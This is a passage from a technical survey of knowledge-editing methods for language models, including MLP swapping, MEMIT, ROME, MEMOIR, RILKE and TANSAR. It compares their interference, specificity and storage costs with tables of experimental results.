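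To edit the model, they assigned new authors to some of the books, trained a fresh MLP on the complete revised list, and put it in place of the old one without adjusting anything else. They tuned ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit separately for each number of edits. In the table, the score is the harmonic mean of the three columns before it, so one low value pulls it down. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the last column gives its value after editing divided by its value before:

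| Facts edited | Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | Score (%) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | MLP swapping | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 1.02 |
| 2% | AlphaEdit | 89.6 | 89.9 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 1.00 |
| 2% | MEMIT | 64.3 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 72.9 | 1.00 |
| 2% | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.24 |
| 10% | MLP swapping | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.02 |
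| 10% | AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 48.2 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 1.01 |
| 10% | MEMIT | 0.4 | 0.3 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 10% | ROME | 83.4 | 83.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.41 |

The perplexity is calculated on every word of the test sentences except the author's name. These sentences follow only a handful of patterns, so the 2% rise with swapping doesn't measure the effect on text in general.

At 10%, ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the old ones, while MEMIT kept the old facts but wrote almost none of the new ones. The MLP's keys have only 512 entries, and it holds 32 facts per dimension. By the leverage identity, if an edit changes only $W$ and gives one fact exactly its new value, the squared disturbances to the other facts add up, on average, to at least 31 times the squared change in the edited fact's value.

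Swapping in a new MLP avoids this bound, which applies to a fixed set of keys. The new MLP also has new weights in the part that computes the keys, so training can rearrange the keys and fit all the facts together. The remaining limit is that the revised list must fit in an MLP of the same size. Changing authors does not lengthen the list, so an MLP that could hold the original pairs can probably hold the revised ones too, however many revisions came before.

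A swapped-in MLP cannot in general reproduce all the preserved values exactly, because it has only about 393,000 weights, while the values of 16,384 facts, with 256 entries each, amount to 4.2 million numbers. But it comes close enough for the right author to rank first.

Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with an MLP twice as wide, whose weights they calculated with a formula instead of training. Swapping still scored above 98% with 10% of the facts edited, and the best competing editor now reached 84.7%. More key dimensions should help incremental editors, although the different origin of the weights may also have contributed to the improvement. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from an earlier version of the experiment. With 10% of the facts edited, swapping doubled the editing score of the existing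 methods and raised the loss on words other than the answers by about 3%.

It is much less clear that swapping would work in a large language model. The method needs a complete list of the facts in the MLP, and nobody has one for a pretrained model. A pretrained model's MLP layers also process every token of every text, and several layers may contribute to one answer. In the experiment, by contrast, each title and name was a single token, and there was only one relation to learn.

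Attention can also store facts. In related tests, Garcia and colleagues required a trained transformer to keep working after they replaced its MLP with one that stored entirely different facts. This worked only after they removed the connection that carries a token's vector past the attention layer and held two of attention's matrices fixed. When the transformer only had to recall the facts it was trained on, the same number of MLP parameters supported two to eight times as many facts, and they infer that the attention layer was helping to store them. If attention does the same in an ordinary transformer, replacing the MLP would leave part of the old memory in place.

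### Making features more orthogonal

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce the overlap itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs has 65,536 directions $f_j$ for vectors with 2,304 entries, and it uses 20 of them at a time. They trained it to reconstruct the model's vectors while keeping down the penalty

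$$\lambda\sum_{j<k}(f_j\cdot f_k)^2 .$$

They then placed the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that everything the later layers receive passes through it. They fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems while keeping the directions fixed.

Whatever the penalty, the squared dot products of a direction of length one with all the others sum to at least 27 on average, by the counting argument that gave $N/d-1$ for keys. This sum also appears in a theorem by Miller and colleagues, which bounds how far a change of size $\delta$ in feature $j$ distorts the model's output, assuming that the model reads every feature with a plain dot product. The part of the bound that depends on the change is proportional to

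$$\delta^2\sum_{k\ne j}(f_k\cdot f_j)^2 .$$

To test the effect, the researchers found 12 features that stood for men's first names. In 30 word problems, they switched off the feature for the name in the problem and switched on another, for 3,960 combinations in all. The model used the new name in 74.9% of its solutions with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one. Its accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, a stronger penalty also made the new name appear more often.

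The evidence that other features were disturbed less is weaker. If a swap affects only the name, the rest of the solution should keep its wording. The share of the original wording that survived in order was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. A comparison of the features active before and after the swap also slightly favoured the strongest penalty, but it did not favour the weaker ones. A drawback of the strongest penalty was that the model used only about two thirds as many features.

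Isolating features in this way does not isolate facts. The experiment replaced a feature while the model was running and did not change the stored facts. Keys can also overlap even when features are orthogonal, as the example of Curie and Millikan showed. The overlap between the two physicists' keys is probably useful, because it lets a model store what is true of physicists in general once instead of separately for each physicist.

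The autoencoder also acts on the vector passed between layers, and the next MLP computes its keys from that vector nonlinearly. Measuring the overlap coefficient $p$ in that MLP with and without the penalty would show whether any of the penalty's benefit extends to the stored facts.

### Giving each edit its own store

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, leave the pretrained matrix $W$ untouched and add a second matrix $W_m$ of the same size, which starts at zero. The layer's output becomes

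$$v = Wk + W_m\,(m\odot k),$$

where $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones that lets only some entries of the key through. An edit trains only the columns of $W_m$ that its mask selects.

To choose the mask, MEMOIR averages the key over all tokens of the prompt, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and finds the largest entries. It then applies a fixed random permutation to their positions, so that edits do not concentrate on the entries that matter most to the model. Similar prompts get similar masks. When a new prompt arrives, MEMOIR compares the prompt's mask with those of all earlier edits. If the closest mask overlaps enough, the layer uses it. Otherwise the layer switches $W_m$ off and returns exactly $Wk$.

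Below the threshold, interference with the original facts is therefore zero, even if the preserved keys span the whole key space. The condition for a lossless edit does not rule this out, because it applies to one matrix that multiplies every key. The switch makes the layer's output a nonlinear function of the key, so if a key is a combination of other keys, its value need not be the same combination of their values.

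The edits can still disturb one another through shared columns. Suppose that edit $i$ adds $\delta_i(m_i\odot k_i)^{T}$ to $W_m$, as a gradient step on one token would. A prompt that uses the mask of edit $j$ then receives

$$\delta_i\,\big[(m_i\odot k_i)\cdot(m_j\odot k_j)\big],$$

which is Kohonen's crosstalk restricted to the columns in both masks. If each mask selected 1,000 of 14,336 columns at random, two masks would share about 70. After 1,000 edits, each column would also have served about 70 of them. Masks therefore thin out the interference between edits without removing it, and similar edits share the most columns. Wang and colleagues continued to 15,000 successive edits and report a better balance of efficacy, generalisation and specificity than earlier methods achieved.

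Sparse memory fine-tuning applies a similar idea to models that already contain a memory layer, a large table of slots of which the model reads only a few for each token. Training on new facts changes only the slots that the model reads much more for those facts than for ordinary text. A fact that should stay the same is then at risk only if the model reads some of the same slots to recall it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, keep edits out of the model's weight matrices altogether. Their method, RILKE, trains a small module for each edit, which changes the vector $h$ at one of the middle layers:

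$$h' = h + R^{T}(Ah+b-Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ are a few orthonormal vectors. The module replaces the components of $h$ along these vectors with $Ah+b$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Each module's label is the vector $h$ at the end of the edited question. A new question activates the module with the most similar label if the cosine similarity is at least 0.9. During training, the method adds noise to $h$ so that the module also works for paraphrases.

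After RILKE made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model was tested on questions with long, free-form answers. The similarity in meaning between its answers and the targets was 1.00 for the original questions and 0.96 for paraphrases. No other method exceeded 0.81 for the original questions or 0.68 for paraphrases. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.3% before editing to 62.2% after.

The external memory in *TANSAR* keeps a list of every stored association beside its Kohonen matrix. For a question that requires several facts, it searches the list for a chain of associations that fit together, and returns only their terms:

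$$\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{chain}}(q\cdot k_u)\,z_u ,$$

where $q$ is the query and $z_u$ the value stored under key $k_u$. The other associations cause no crosstalk because their terms are missing from the sum. In a test with about 3,450 associations in 1,024 dimensions, questions required two to four facts each. Reading the chain gave 99.5% correct answers, and reading the full matrix gave 1.3%. The full matrix did far better in a simpler test with exact keys and random values, where it identified at least 99.5% of 4,096 stored items. Noisy queries and clustered facts therefore matter as much as the number of associations.

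The multi-fact test used artificial graphs, with simulated vectors in place of a language model's hidden states, so it gives little evidence of how well a real model would address such a memory.

### Errors in choosing the store

With separate stores, an unrelated answer can change only if the question activates a store that it should not. Liu and colleagues found that more than 93% of paraphrases reached the right module and that more than 98% of irrelevant questions activated none. Their results after 3,000 ZsRE edits show what the remaining errors can do. GRACE overwrites an activation with a stored one when it finds a close match, and WISE trains a side copy of an MLP layer:

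| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRACE | 46 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WISE | 62 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RILKE | 99 | 71 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RILKE | 98 | 70 | 86 |

RILKE does not change the original weights, so its missing 6 and 14 points of specificity must come from modules being applied to questions they were not meant for. GRACE made no such errors, but it hardly ever applied an edit to a paraphrase of the original question. Raising RILKE's threshold would reduce its errors but also make it miss more paraphrases.

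A linear memory faces the same conflict between paraphrases and unrelated facts. But when an unrelated fact partly overlaps with the edited one, a ROME edit applies only part of its change to that fact, which may be too small to overcome the decoding margin. A threshold applies either the whole change or none of it, so small overlaps have no effect, but an unrelated fact whose overlap exceeds the threshold receives the full change.

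Wrong activations should also become more common as modules accumulate, because each new label is another possible match. If 1,000 modules wrongly activate for 2% of unrelated questions, and each label contributes independently, 10,000 modules would do so for about 18%. The increase could be smaller, since the same ambiguous questions may match many labels.

A filter can stop a memory from answering when confidence is low, but it also blocks some correct answers. In one *TANSAR* test, half of the questions were about facts not in the memory, and without a filter the memory would have answered only 34% of all questions correctly. A filter calibrated to keep errors below 5% accepted 16.8% of the questions, and all of those answers were correct. The filter therefore rejected about half of the questions that the memory could have answered correctly.

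An old fact and its replacement have nearly the same key, so similarity doesn't help in choosing between them. *TANSAR* adds a rule for each edit that excludes the old association from every chain. Without these rules, 25.1% of answers contradicted an edit. A modern Hopfield memory, which gives nearly all the weight to the closest keys, had the same problem and contradicted edits in 22% to 24% of answers. Once the experimenters deleted the old associations, the Hopfield memory answered every question correctly, slightly better than *TANSAR*. Keeping track of which facts are out of date therefore removed the contradictions. An editor cannot simply delete the old fact from a pretrained model, because the model doesn't store it as a separate entry.

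### What separate storage costs

A separate store of facts grows with every edit, whereas a matrix that superimposes its facts stays the same size. RILKE's modules take 96 MiB for 1,000 edits. At that rate, a million edits would need about 94 GiB, roughly six times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. *TANSAR* has the same problem. In its timing test, the matrix had 8.4 million entries, but the keys and values of the 20,000 listed associations took up 123 million numbers.

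Edits can share a module to save space, but interference then returns. Liu and colleagues grouped edits with similar labels and trained one module per group, which reduced storage to 29 MiB. Similarity to the target fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for paraphrases and hardly changed for the original questions. This works only if the edits in a group are available together. In ten groups of about 13 edits each, a shared module reached 1.00 on the original questions when it learned the whole group at once, and 0.74 when it learned the edits one after another. Later edits had damaged earlier ones, as happens when a single matrix is edited sequentially.

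MEMOIR instead limits its storage by keeping $W_m$ the same size. Only the list of masks grows, so more edits have to share each column.

The designs also differ in when they require computation. MLP swapping adds no computation when the model answers a question, but every revision requires training a new MLP on the full list. RILKE and MEMOIR compare each prompt with all stored labels or masks. Liu and colleagues found that this adds negligible delay in RILKE. Updating *TANSAR*'s memory takes about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, because it only adds one term to the matrix and an entry to the list.

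Separate storage makes edits easy to undo. Removing a RILKE module restores the original model for the questions that activated it, and subtracting an association's term from *TANSAR*'s matrix leaves the matrix as if the association had never been stored. MEMOIR's edits are harder to remove because later edits may have trained the same columns.

The same separation limits what an edit can influence. If a module stores the edited fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a paraphrase of the edited question should activate it. A question about which river flows past the tower may not, and the model would then answer from its old knowledge. Lowering the activation threshold would make the module respond to more such questions, but also to more unrelated ones. *TANSAR* handles consequences by linking facts explicitly in a graph, so someone has to supply the links.
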